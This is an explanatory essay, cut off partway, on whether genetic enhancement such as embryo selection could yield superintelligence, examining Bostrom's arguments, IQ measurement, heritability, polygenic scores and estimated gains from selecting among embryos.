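# Can biological enhancement of human intelligence produce superintelligence, and does it matter whether human intelligence is rising?

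## What superintelligence, IQ and enhancement mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most writing about the idea concerns computers, but Bostrom also considered a biological route in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought that genetic selection and related techniques could produce people who reach at least weak forms of superintelligence, and that a large society of such people might itself count as a superintelligence.

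The first question is whether biological enhancement could produce superintelligence, and the second is whether it matters if human intelligence is already rising without it. They usually come up together because average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century. Enhancement can therefore look like a continuation of that rise or, to anyone who thinks the rise has stopped or was never real, like an attempt to work against the trend. The questions are also linked because forecasts of what enhancement could do and reports of how populations have changed are both given in IQ points, which are a less straightforward unit than they look.

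### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what a superintelligent mind is made of, so a brain, a computer or a network of either could in principle qualify. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because its skill is limited to chess. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation, a software copy of a scanned brain, which at ten thousand times normal speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. Bostrom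 compares that difference in quality to the one between people and chimpanzees, dolphins or elephants. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune despite otherwise normal cognition. If lacking one brain circuit can remove a talent, there may be other talents that no human has ever had because no human brain has the circuits for them.

Some forms of superintelligence are harder to measure than others. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide from an online reading group on the book, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. According to the guide, there is no obvious way to multiply quality by a factor, or rule for how performance on such a task would scale with IQ.

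Enhanced people would still think with neurons, which by Bostrom's figures fire at most about 200 times a second, and there is no reason to expect genetic selection to multiply that rate by a thousand. So if biological enhancement can produce superintelligence, it would have to be the quality or collective form rather than the speed form.

Bostrom has changed his view on whether a group can be a superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) measured superintelligence against the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills, and excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they were not intellects and that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he accepted groups, but set a high threshold relative to the abilities of the early twenty-first century. A world population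 50% larger would fall well short. He also no longer required wisdom, since a society might solve almost any technical problem and still get a few vital matters wrong. A society of gifted people could therefore qualify under the later account but not the earlier one.

*machine learning futures 6* (2016), a critical essay on the book, objects that a better definition of intelligence would have resolved some of the surrounding disputes. It argues that people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another and plan together, which makes individual intelligence hard to separate from collective intelligence. This argument is about how intelligence arose, so we can still compare one person with another today. But it is a reason not to treat an enhanced person's achievements as the product of one brain, since even the most gifted mathematician builds on other people's mathematics.

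### What "weak" means

The word *weak* has had two conflicting senses in this literature. Bostrom (1998) applied "weak superintelligence" to a human-like brain running at an accelerated clock speed in *FAQ*, a mailing-list post from August of that year. A copy of a person running a thousand times faster than the original would be weak in this sense. Strong superintelligence also had to be qualitatively better, since no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one.

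Even then he warned that the line might not be clear-cut. A post on another list, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI*, gives one reason. If a strong superintelligence is computable, people could in principle simulate it step by step and so do whatever it does. The argument is sound, but no group of people will ever have the time and patience such a simulation would take.

In the 2014 book, Bostrom uses "weak forms" differently. He never formally defines the phrase, but he applies it to biological enhancement, which he imagines producing new generations who are on average smarter than any human who has yet lived. "Weak" here means smarter than every human so far, by a limited margin. An enhanced person with ordinary neurons could be weakly superintelligent in this sense but would not be in the older one.

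The later sense is awkward because superintelligence by definition *greatly* exceeds human performance, and a limited margin may not be great enough. Someone could accept that biology will produce people cleverer than anyone in history and still deny that they are superintelligent.

### IQ as a rank

An intelligence test yields a raw score, roughly the number of items a person gets right. The test's publisher converts raw scores into ranks by comparing them with the results of a reference sample, typically a few thousand people across the age range who have already taken the same test. The publisher then places each rank on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The formula is IQ = 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations a person is above or below the average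 for their age.

On an exact bell curve, each score then corresponds to a definite rarity:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | about 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

The lower rows have no people in them, because among some eight billion humans the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. Tests cannot measure scores that high, since a sample of a few thousand people contains almost nobody above 150, and many tests stop near 160. Scores above 200 in popular biographies mostly come from an older method, which divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who performs like a ten-year-old gets 200, but that score does not measure what the same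 person can do at forty.

An IQ of 200 or 300 can still appear in a genetic forecast, and Bostrom's table of possible gains runs past 100 points. Such a number is an extrapolation. The forecaster adds up predicted genetic effects and expresses the sum in units of today's spread of scores, extending the scale past anyone who has been measured. The arithmetic may be correct, but nobody knows what a person with such a score could do. Some evidence suggests that differences near the top of the human range matter. *SRG 4*, an earlier guide from the same reading group, cites work by Robertson and colleagues in which cognitive performance predicted later occupational success even among students in the top 1% of quantitative ability. But the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135, far below 200.

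IQ is a rank, so its average cannot move. Publishers re-norm their tests every decade or two by drawing a fresh sample and setting its mean to 100 again. If a technology raised everyone's ability by the same large amount, the average IQ on the next edition would still be 100. Similarly, if every pupil in a class grows five centimetres, their order by height stays the same. A tape measure would record the growth, but intelligence testing has no equivalent. To detect change over time, researchers have to give old tests to new people and score them against the old norms, which is how they found gains of about three points a decade. It is unclear whether those were gains in ability, because people can get better at a test without getting better at much else.

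That possibility is one reason psychologists speak of a general factor, or *g*. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing patterns or repeating digits backwards. In the simplest model, a person's score on test *j* equals λ*ⱼ*·*g* + *sⱼ*, where λ*ⱼ* is the strength of the test's connection with the common factor and *sⱼ* is the part specific to that test, including luck on the day. The common factor often accounts for about 40 to 50% of the differences between people across a broad set of tests. It summarizes how people differ and doesn't correspond to any single organ or substance. A drug or a school reform could raise *s* on a few tests without changing *g*. The different abilities also might not keep rising together in people far beyond the present range.

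### A person far above von Neumann

A commenter in *SRG 4* proposes a case that tests all these terms. The commenter imagines someone three standard deviations above John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who did major work in quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design. Nobody has a trustworthy IQ for von Neumann. If he was one in a billion, the imagined person would be nine standard deviations above the mean, with a nominal IQ of 235, which falls in the empty part of the table.

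The commenter grants that this person, given time to study, could perhaps master any single field better than any human, but points out that the person could not master all of them. Suppose a very able student needs five years to reach the front of a field and this person needs one. In a working life of fifty years, this person could reach the front of fifty fields, with no time left to keep up with any of them. Ordinary specialists would know more and do better work in every other field.

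The person is not superintelligent if the definition concerns what someone can do at a given moment, because fifty fields are not virtually all domains of interest. If it concerns what someone could do in any one field after preparation, the person seems to meet the breadth requirement. Bostrom's phrase "cognitive performance" favours the first reading, while the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" favours the second, because it has much to do with how well a person learns. Elsewhere in the book he requires only superiority over the best current minds across "many" very general domains, which is easier to meet.

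Even on the generous reading, a person 45 nominal points above von Neumann would rank far above him, but no one can show that the gap resembles the one between a human and a chimpanzee. The case therefore supports at most weak superintelligence in the 2014 sense. A biological argument for anything more would have to rely on groups, since a thousand such people could divide among themselves the fields that one could not cover alone.

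### Enhancement, heritability and genetic prediction

Biological enhancement means raising cognitive ability through changes to the body, such as better nutrition, drugs, embryo selection and gene editing. Bostrom treats brain-computer implants as a separate route. He expects only modest gains from measures such as adding iodine to salt or removing lead from the environment, which mostly help people whose development would otherwise suffer. He focuses instead on genetics. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) presents genetic selection as a complement to education and nutrition.

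Calculations of what genetic selection could achieve begin with heritability, the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Statisticians measure differences by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so for IQ the total is 15² = 225. They divide the genetic part in two. Additive effects simply sum: each copy of a variant shifts the trait by the same small amount, whatever other variants the person carries. The remainder comes from combinations, where the effect of one variant depends on another. Selection works mainly through the additive part, because parents pass on single variants and break up the combinations. The usual measure, narrow-sense heritability, is therefore

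h² = additive genetic variance ÷ total variance.

If h² is 0.5, a round figure used for illustration, the additive variance is 112.5 and the standard deviation of additive genetic values is 10.6 points. Full siblings differ less than strangers because, with random mating, only about half of the additive variance lies within families. This leaves a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the possible children of an average couple. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, two quantities determine how well embryo selection works, namely this within-family variation and how accurately a genetic score can tell siblings apart.

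The score is a polygenic score. To build one, researchers compare the DNA of very large numbers of people and estimate, for each of many common variants, how much higher or lower the trait tends to be with each extra copy. To score a new person or an embryo, they multiply each estimate by the number of copies present (0, 1 or 2) and add up the results. They don't need to know what any variant does, and each one has little effect. A commenter in *SRG 4* discusses a study of height in which about 9,500 variants together accounted for some 29% of the variance.

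Such scores explain less of the variation in intelligence than they could in principle. In 2014, *SRG 4* cited an estimate that common variants underlie about half of the variation in one kind of adult intelligence, but the scores it cited predicted only 1 or 2% of it. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using evidence from 2016 and 2017, put the possible share at more than 33% of the variance in intelligence test scores, or more than 44% with better testing, and treated it as an upper bound on selection with common variants. Larger studies have since narrowed the gap but not closed it. If a score explains 2% of the variance in IQ among strangers, their predicted IQs have a standard deviation of only 2.1 points (15 × √0.02), compared with 8.6 points if it explains 33%. Both figures would be smaller among siblings.

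The additive model is also most reliable for genomes similar to those of people alive today. Genes do act in combination, as critics sometimes point out, but additive effects can still account for most of the genetic variance among living people because most of them carry ordinary mixtures of variants. The same small effects might not keep adding up in a genome unlike any that has existed.

Finally, heritability describes differences between people and does not fix their average. If better schooling raised every child's IQ in a country by ten points, the mean would rise by ten points, but the variance and the heritability would not change. A trait can also have low heritability even though genes build it. The number of fingers on a hand is an example, because most of the variation comes from accidents. A heritability of 0.5 or 0.8 for IQ is thus compatible with a large rise or fall in a population's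 average IQ from non-genetic causes.

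## Bostrom's argument from enhanced people to superintelligence

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, makes the case for a biological route in about eight pages of his second chapter. He mixes the argument with forecasts about regulation, public opinion and the choices of would-be parents, and he doesn't number its steps. Without the forecasts, it has four premises:

1. Biological means can raise human cognitive ability.
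2. The gains can accumulate until people are more able than anyone who has lived so far.
3. Such people, singly or as an organised society, would be at least weakly superintelligent.
4. Enhanced people would speed up both further biological enhancement and the development of machine intelligence.

Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion that biotechnology can produce at least weak superintelligence. Premise 4 supports a different conclusion, that enhanced people would make stronger forms of superintelligence arrive sooner, most likely in machines. This second conclusion also requires premise 1, since it assumes that there are enhanced people. It doesn't require premises 2 and 3, because having more people as able as today's best computer scientists would probably speed up computer science even if none of them surpassed those scientists.

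Bostrom also argues that anyone imagining the second half of this century should allow for genetically enhanced voters, inventors and scientists. This conclusion follows from premise 1 and an estimate of how soon parents would adopt the technology.

### The grounds for each premise

Hardly anyone would deny premise 1 for children who lack iodine or grow up around lead, but it is harder to establish for healthy, well-fed children. Bostrom doubts that any drug could make such a child dramatically more intelligent, because a brain's performance depends on many finely balanced processes, especially while the embryo is developing. Gene therapy in adults would have to get new genes into a very large number of brain cells, and even then could only adjust a brain that had already formed. Embryo selection avoids both difficulties because it happens before the brain exists and doesn't require inserting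 genes. Clinics were already testing embryos for conditions such as Huntington's disease when Bostrom wrote. He adds that the simplest forms of selection might need little safety testing, since the clinic might have implanted the chosen embryo anyway.

Premise 2 is harder to support, because a single choice among a few embryos can only pick the best of what two parents would have produced. Bostrom therefore relies on repeated selection in the laboratory and, further off, on correcting the hundreds of slightly harmful mutations that he thinks each person may carry. He also argues more generally that evolution greatly increased intelligence in the human lineage without any planning, and he sees no reason to think it stopped at the highest level a biological brain can reach. He suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization",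 since the first species clever enough to do so would have filled that niche before a cleverer one could evolve.

This is a good reason to doubt that present humans are at a ceiling, but it is weaker evidence about how far the proposed methods could go. Evolution had millions of years and changed the size and layout of the brain, whereas embryo selection mostly recombines variants that people already carry. The remark about the stupidest possible species also depends on the assumption that civilisation followed soon after our ancestors became capable of it. *Homo sapiens* lived for about two hundred thousand years or more before farming began, so sparse populations and little accumulated knowledge may also have delayed civilisation. In that case, humans may have been well above the minimum by the time they built cities.

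Premise 3 has an individual version, about what each enhanced person could do, and a collective one. In the collective version, a world with many such people might be a collective superintelligence if its culture, schools and communications were good enough. This requires the technology to work and many parents to use it. Bostrom expects people to resist it at first and then imitate each other, because parents and governments would not want to fall behind those who adopted it first. His precedent is in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A few years before the first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978, only 18% of Americans said they would use IVF to treat their own infertility, but 53% said so in a poll shortly after the birth. The precedent is loose, because IVF gives a child to people who could not otherwise have one. In a 2004 poll that Bostrom also cites, only 28% of Americans approved of embryo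 selection for strength or intelligence.

Bostrom's confidence in premise 3 varies. He first writes that a population of enhanced people "might" be a collective superintelligence, and later that enhancement "probably" has the potential to produce at least weak forms of superintelligence. When he lists his conclusions, he calls at least weak forms achievable, without the "probably". In the chapter summary, he writes that biological enhancement would "at best" result in relatively weak forms. The last two claims are compatible only if biology can produce weak superintelligence but nothing stronger, which is probably what he means.

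Bostrom supports premise 4 mainly with a thought experiment. He asks how fast artificial intelligence would progress if the average person matched von Neumann or Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, and millions of people far surpassed both. The assumption behind the thought experiment appears in an earlier essay, also called *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

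Some evidence counts against a simple version of that assumption. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) reports that the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between funding for a technology and its later rate of progress. She was addressing the idea that an AI system able to improve itself would suddenly progress much faster, so her finding bears on enhanced people only indirectly. Funding is also a poor measure of talent, since a larger budget mostly hires more researchers of the same kind, and someone like von Neumann may have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have. Still, some experiments take years however clever their designer is, and if extra effort often fails to speed up a field, it isn't safe to assume that extra ability would speed it up in proportion.

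### Superintelligent people, or a step toward machines?

Whether enhanced people would be superintelligent is a separate question from whether they would help to create something else that is. They might be weakly superintelligent and yet do little to hasten machine intelligence, for example if its progress depended mostly on the supply of computer hardware. Or they might hasten it a great deal without being more intelligent than the smartest people who have already lived. Bostrom notes, in discussing the cloning of exceptionally talented people, that even a relatively small increase in the number of such people might have a significant effect.

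In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an essay for a general audience, Bostrom (2014) claims only that enhancing human biology would be a step toward *machine* superintelligence, and perhaps the most attractive path to it. He argues that enhancement would hasten the day when machines overtook people, rather than let people keep up, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He favours it anyway, since he would rather have more competent people in charge of the transition, even if it came somewhat sooner.

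Bostrom's 2009 essay similarly described drugs, genetic selection and better institutions as ways to increase intelligence, and introduced the word "superintelligence" only when it turned to machines. He has therefore held more consistently that enhancement leads to superintelligent machines than that enhanced people would themselves be superintelligent. The book makes the latter claim in a weak form, and its next chapter adds that machines will outclass even enhanced biological humans.

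Bostrom also argues that anyone who accepts that enhancement is feasible should be somewhat more confident that machine intelligence is feasible. Even if present-day humans were not clever enough to build it, which he sees no reason to believe, enhanced humans might be. The argument is about what is possible in the long run, so it would hold even if machine intelligence arrived long before any enhanced child grew up.

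### Good, Vinge and the improvement of people

The mathematician I. J. Good argued before Bostrom's book that a greater intelligence would create a still greater one, in a 1965 passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could presumably design even better ones. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

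A comment in *SRG 4* restates the argument with people in place of machines. An ultraintelligent person would surpass everyone else at every intellectual activity. Improving people is an intellectual activity, so this person could produce even better people, and so on. The commenter asks whether the argument works.

One reply is that the biological version of the argument works as well as Good's original and has the same weaknesses. Another is that Good's phrase "far surpass" is vague, and that creating a greater intelligence may take resources that even a superior mind lacks. A wasp that was far better than other wasps at everything wasps do with their minds would be ultraintelligent by the standard of wasps, but it still could not build a simple calculating machine. Both versions of the argument overlook that being better than everyone else at a task doesn't mean being good enough to succeed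 at it. The best geneticist in history, for example, might still be unable to produce a better geneticist.

Brundage also reports a different objection to the machine version, from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson argues that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks through having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it, and no one project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. This objection has less force against genetic selection, which works on many small effects at once and doesn't need a single place to improve. Premise 4 also doesn't require one project to pull ahead, only that enhanced people speed up progress, which is a much weaker claim than Good's claim of an explosion.

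The philosopher David Pearce defends an intelligence explosion in people themselves. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he argues that humans will rewrite their own genetic code, starting with single genes, then clusters, and eventually hundreds of genes. They would use narrow AI (software for limited tasks) to find and correct faults in the code, and each improvement would help with the next. Pearce expects this feedback to produce what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence. He sees AI as a tool for creating biological superintelligence, which is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's view.

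Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had by then brought the idea to a wider audience with a 1993 essay that, according to Bostrom, coined the term "technological singularity". Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the human mind. He used "intelligence amplification" mainly to mean using computers to extend what people can do, and thought this might be easier than building an artificial mind from scratch because the human brain can already do the hardest parts. He remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. This kind of amplification doesn't change the brain, so evidence that it works is not evidence that biological enhancement works.

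### How Bostrom ranks the paths

Bostrom compares five paths to superintelligence and expects most from machines:

| Path | Could it lead to superintelligence? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes, and plausibly first | Very high ultimate limits, but great uncertainty about how much work remains |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes, but probably after AI | Needs better technology more than new theory |
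| Biological enhancement | Weak forms at best | Clearly feasible, but slow and limited by the brain |
| Networks and organisations | Perhaps weak collective forms in the long run | Already improving, but the gains may be narrow |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Unlikely | Surgical risk, and little benefit over a screen and keyboard |

Bostrom's ranking of the paths to superintelligence depends on what he is comparing. He puts machines first for ultimate power because software can run on faster components and a trained program can be copied at once, while every child has to start learning from the beginning. Biology and emulation rank higher on certainty. Emulation copies an existing brain, so nobody has to understand how thinking works, but it was a distant prospect when he wrote. Biologists had known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since the mid-1980s, and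 nobody had yet emulated it. Networks and organisations rank first for immediate effect because they are constantly improving.

Biology ranks low mainly because children take so long to grow up. Bostrom allowed five to ten years to collect enough genetic data, ten years for parents to take up selection in large numbers, and twenty to twenty-five years for the children to become productive. Counted from 2014, that gives a date between 2049 and 2059. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) estimates that a more ambitious programme would take fifteen to thirty years to reach wide use, with at least twenty more before the children contribute to science, which points to about 2060 to 2075. The expected date seems to have slipped by about the eleven years that passed between the two estimates, though they are not for quite the same thing. If machine superintelligence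 arrives before these dates, enhanced people will have played little part in producing it. Bostrom recognised this, and gave enhanced generations a growing role especially in scenarios where machine intelligence is delayed beyond the middle of the century.

Bostrom argues against brain–computer interfaces partly because implants can cause infection and bleeding, and a healthy person would want a large benefit before accepting that risk. He doubts that the benefit exists, because the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the slow part of thinking is making sense of information rather than taking it in. He also doubts that people could send thoughts directly to one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. He credits an experiment in which an implant made rats better at a simple memory task than they normally are, but questions whether the method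 could handle many memories, or parts of the brain with more complicated wiring.

### Do several paths make arrival more likely?

Bostrom argues that the number of paths should increase our confidence that superintelligence will eventually arrive, because if one is blocked we can still take another. The reasoning is easiest to see with invented numbers. If several paths are independent and path *i* has probability *pᵢ* of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is

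P = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

If five independent paths each have a 30% chance of success, P, the probability that at least one succeeds, is about 83%. With two such paths, P is 51%. If the five paths all succeed or fail together, P is only 30%, the same as with one path.

A commenter in *SRG 4* objects that there aren't really many paths to superintelligence and that they are not independent. The commenter thinks organisations are already about as intelligent as they are likely to get, and that enhancement and brain interfaces have limits. That leaves only brain emulation and AI, which the commenter also calls dubious. Someone replies that a team of people working with ever better AI has no upper limit. The answer given is that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

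Bostrom's chapter supports part of the objection. He thinks an interface that translates one brain's activity into another's would probably be as hard to build as general AI. He expects partial success with brain emulation to give programmers ideas for AI that borrows from the brain. He finds Vinge's suggestion that the internet might wake up plausible only if engineers gradually build better software into the web, which would make it a version of the AI path. Biological enhancement depends less on the other paths because it relies on genetics and reproductive medicine. Geneticists could continue their work even if computer scientists ran into an obstacle specific to software.

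But dependence between paths can also make superintelligence more likely to arrive. If enhanced people would speed up AI research, for example, success in biology makes success in AI more likely. Dependence does harm when the paths share a cause of failure, such as a collapse of scientific research or a limit on intelligence that applies to both brains and computers. Bostrom claims only that having several paths should raise our confidence that superintelligence will arrive, which is true unless every path would fail in the same circumstances. The objection shows that the increase may be small.

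### The critique

The main criticism of the biological argument is that Bostrom asserts, but doesn't show, that modest gains can lead to superintelligence, and that the record of human ability from which they would start is in dispute. *SRG 4* notes that the twentieth-century rise in test scores may be ending, and in 2002 Bostrom himself discussed whether inherited ability might fall. Several writers each make part of the criticism. Brundage, who admired the book, thought that settling such disagreements would take a detailed account of how far intelligence can be improved. He called the book "highly tentative and caveated" in important respects, which he thought appropriate at so early a stage. He also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggests that AI research may one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity and that human intelligence may face it too. This could explain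 why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than we do, are not superintelligent. Bengio offers this only as an informed guess, and the commenter who wrote that enhancement has limits did not say where they lie. These writers give reasons to doubt premise 2, but none of them shows that it is false. Whether the gains can accumulate beyond the present human range depends first on how large they are.

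## How much choosing among embryos could raise intelligence

Embryo selection adds a genetic test to in vitro fertilisation. A woman takes hormones that ripen several eggs at once, a doctor collects the eggs, and a laboratory fertilises them and grows the embryos for a few days. An embryologist then removes a few cells from each embryo, and the laboratory reads their DNA at a very large number of positions to calculate a polygenic score for each embryo. The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score first. If that embryo doesn't lead to a birth, the clinic transfers the one with the next-highest score.

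The gain from selection is the difference in expected IQ between a child from the top-scoring embryo and one from an embryo picked at random. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that in 2016 selection would cost a couple already using IVF an extra $1,500 or so, plus about $200 per embryo. According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, patients in some countries can already have embryos screened for risk of diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia.

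### The formula

The expected gain is the product of three quantities:

gain = E(*n*) × *r* × σ

E(*n*) is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. Among siblings, *r* is the correlation between score and outcome, which measures the prediction's accuracy, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The top embryo's score is on average E(*n*) standard deviations above the family mean. Because prediction is imperfect, only a fraction *r* of that advantage carries over to the outcome, and multiplying by σ converts the result into IQ points.

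With two embryos, the first factor, E(2), is 0.56, because two random draws differ by 2/√π standard deviations on average, or about 1.13, and the better one is half that distance above their mean. If the laboratory knew every additive genetic effect exactly, *r* would be 1 and σ would be the genetic spread among siblings, which came to 7.5 points in the earlier example. The gain would be 0.56 × 7.5, or about 4.2 points.

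Shulman and Bostrom used the same spread. *Choose the best of your virtual children*, a blog post about their work, reports that they simulated ten million couples, and that 7.5 was a cautious choice from a range of about 7 to 11. The formula reproduces their estimates, shown here beside the gains from a much less accurate score and with a row added for five embryos:

| Embryos | E(*n*) | Gain with perfect knowledge of additive effects | Gain with *r* = 0.3 and σ = 10.6 |
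|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 10.3 |

These are gains over the average embryo. The gap between the best and worst of ten would be twice as large, about 23 points, but couples who don't select for intelligence wouldn't deliberately choose the worst.

Returns diminish because a new embryo helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. The tenth embryo has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so and the thousandth a 1 in 1,000 chance. The improvement also shrinks, because the best embryo so far is already in a part of the bell curve where few embryos fall. With perfect knowledge, the second embryo adds 4.2 points, the third adds 2.1 and the tenth adds 0.4. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds 7.3 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 5.5.

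In the last column, σ is the standard deviation of actual IQ among siblings. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, half of the total variance of 225 lies within families, so σ is √112.5, or about 10.6. If predicted and actual IQs correlate at 0.3 among siblings, choosing one embryo from ten gains 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 4.9 points. Even perfect knowledge of additive genetic effects would raise that correlation to only 0.71 (7.5 ÷ 10.6), because environment and chance also affect IQ.

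The gain is proportional to *r*, but the share of variance a score explains is *r*², so a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

### Realistic scores and real families

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated what selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available could achieve. They could not wait for real embryos to grow up, so they simulated them. For IQ, they started with the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests. They paired these genomes at random to make 500 simulated couples, then generated ten embryos per couple by shuffling the chromosomes as happens when eggs and sperm form.

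Their score came from a study of about 235,000 other people and explained 4.3% of the variance in the men's IQs. Choosing the best of ten embryos raised predicted IQ by about 3 points on average, and choosing the best of five, a typical number from one IVF cycle, by about 2.5. The gain varied between pairs from about 1 point to 7. These results fit the formula, so they don't contradict Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 11.5 points, which assumed a perfect score.

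The embryos were simulated, so the study couldn't check whether the selected ones would have grown into more intelligent people. As a partial test, Karavani and colleagues looked at height in 28 real families with nearly ten adult children on average. They treated the siblings as embryos and "selected" the one with the highest genetic score for height. On average, that sibling was taller than the rest by about as much as the theory predicted. But the selected sibling was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families, and was shorter than the family average in 5. The height score explained about a quarter of the variance in height, far more than the IQ score explained of the variance in IQ, so individual predictions of IQ would have been even less reliable.

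The researchers also calculated how uncertain one child's IQ would remain after selection. They assumed that parents of average IQ chose among ten embryos using a future genetic score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ, and that the score and the parents' own IQs together captured the whole genetic contribution. The child's expected IQ would be about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125, compared with 73 to 127 without selection. The selected child would still have about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

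This uncertainty matters a good deal to a couple paying for the procedure but less to Bostrom's argument, because luck evens out over thousands of children and the average gain remains. In the example with *r* = 0.3, a child from the best of ten embryos would be more intelligent than a child from a randomly chosen embryo about 63% of the time. A couple might never notice this advantage, but it would be clear in a large enough group.

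Karavani and colleagues may slightly understate what very large numbers of embryos could do. They report that 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten, based on an approximation in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of *n*. The exact values of E(*n*) give a ratio of 2.1. The difference doesn't matter in practice while a cycle yields three to eight usable embryos, but it would if laboratories could make eggs from other cells.

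### How accurate could a score become?

Estimates of the best possible gain from ten embryos range from 6 points to 11.5. The authors agree about the formula and differ about how much of the variance in IQ a score could capture:

| Source | What the score captures | Share of variance in IQ | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Every additive effect | 50% (implied by the spread of 7.5) | 11.5 |
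| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | All common variants, estimated from the general population | 33% | 9 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | All common variants, estimated from siblings | 14% | 6 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | A published score | 4.9% | 3.5 |

The sceptical essay gives the lowest upper limit, 6 points, and compares it with the average difference of 8 points between one person's results on two tests taken 30 days apart. This comparison understates the gain's importance, because measurement errors average out over several tests, whereas a real difference in ability would remain.

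The ceiling of 14% also applies only to common variants. Karavani and colleagues cite a family study that attributed more than half of the variation in cognitive ability to rarer variants, which the large genetic studies had missed. Researchers could find some of these by sequencing whole genomes, so a future score could exceed the essay's ceiling even if the essay's arithmetic is correct. Such a score would need much more data than existing ones, because few people carry each rare variant.

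The estimates from siblings and those from the general population differ because a given difference in score tends to predict a smaller difference in IQ between siblings than between strangers. Siblings also differ less in their DNA, but the formula already allows for that. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a guide by the group behind the 2019 study, explains that scores predict IQ partly by picking up a person's ancestry or the kind of home that the parents provide. Suppose a variant has no effect on the brain but is more common in a region with good schools. It will help to predict IQ across the country, but it can't help a couple choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same house.

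Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*. About half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. Scores for height and body mass index lost less predictive power among siblings. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* adds that scores explain up to 18% of the variance in cognitive and educational outcomes. If half of that remains among siblings, the within-family correlation is √0.09, or 0.3, the value in the worked example. This is an optimistic guess for IQ, because 18% is the best result across a set of outcomes that includes education.

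### The company with the strongest claim

Herasight, which sells embryo screening and so has an interest in high figures, has published the strongest results for intelligence. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reported that the company's genetic score explained 16.4% of the variance in performance on a short reasoning test taken by participants in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Earlier scores had explained less than 10%.

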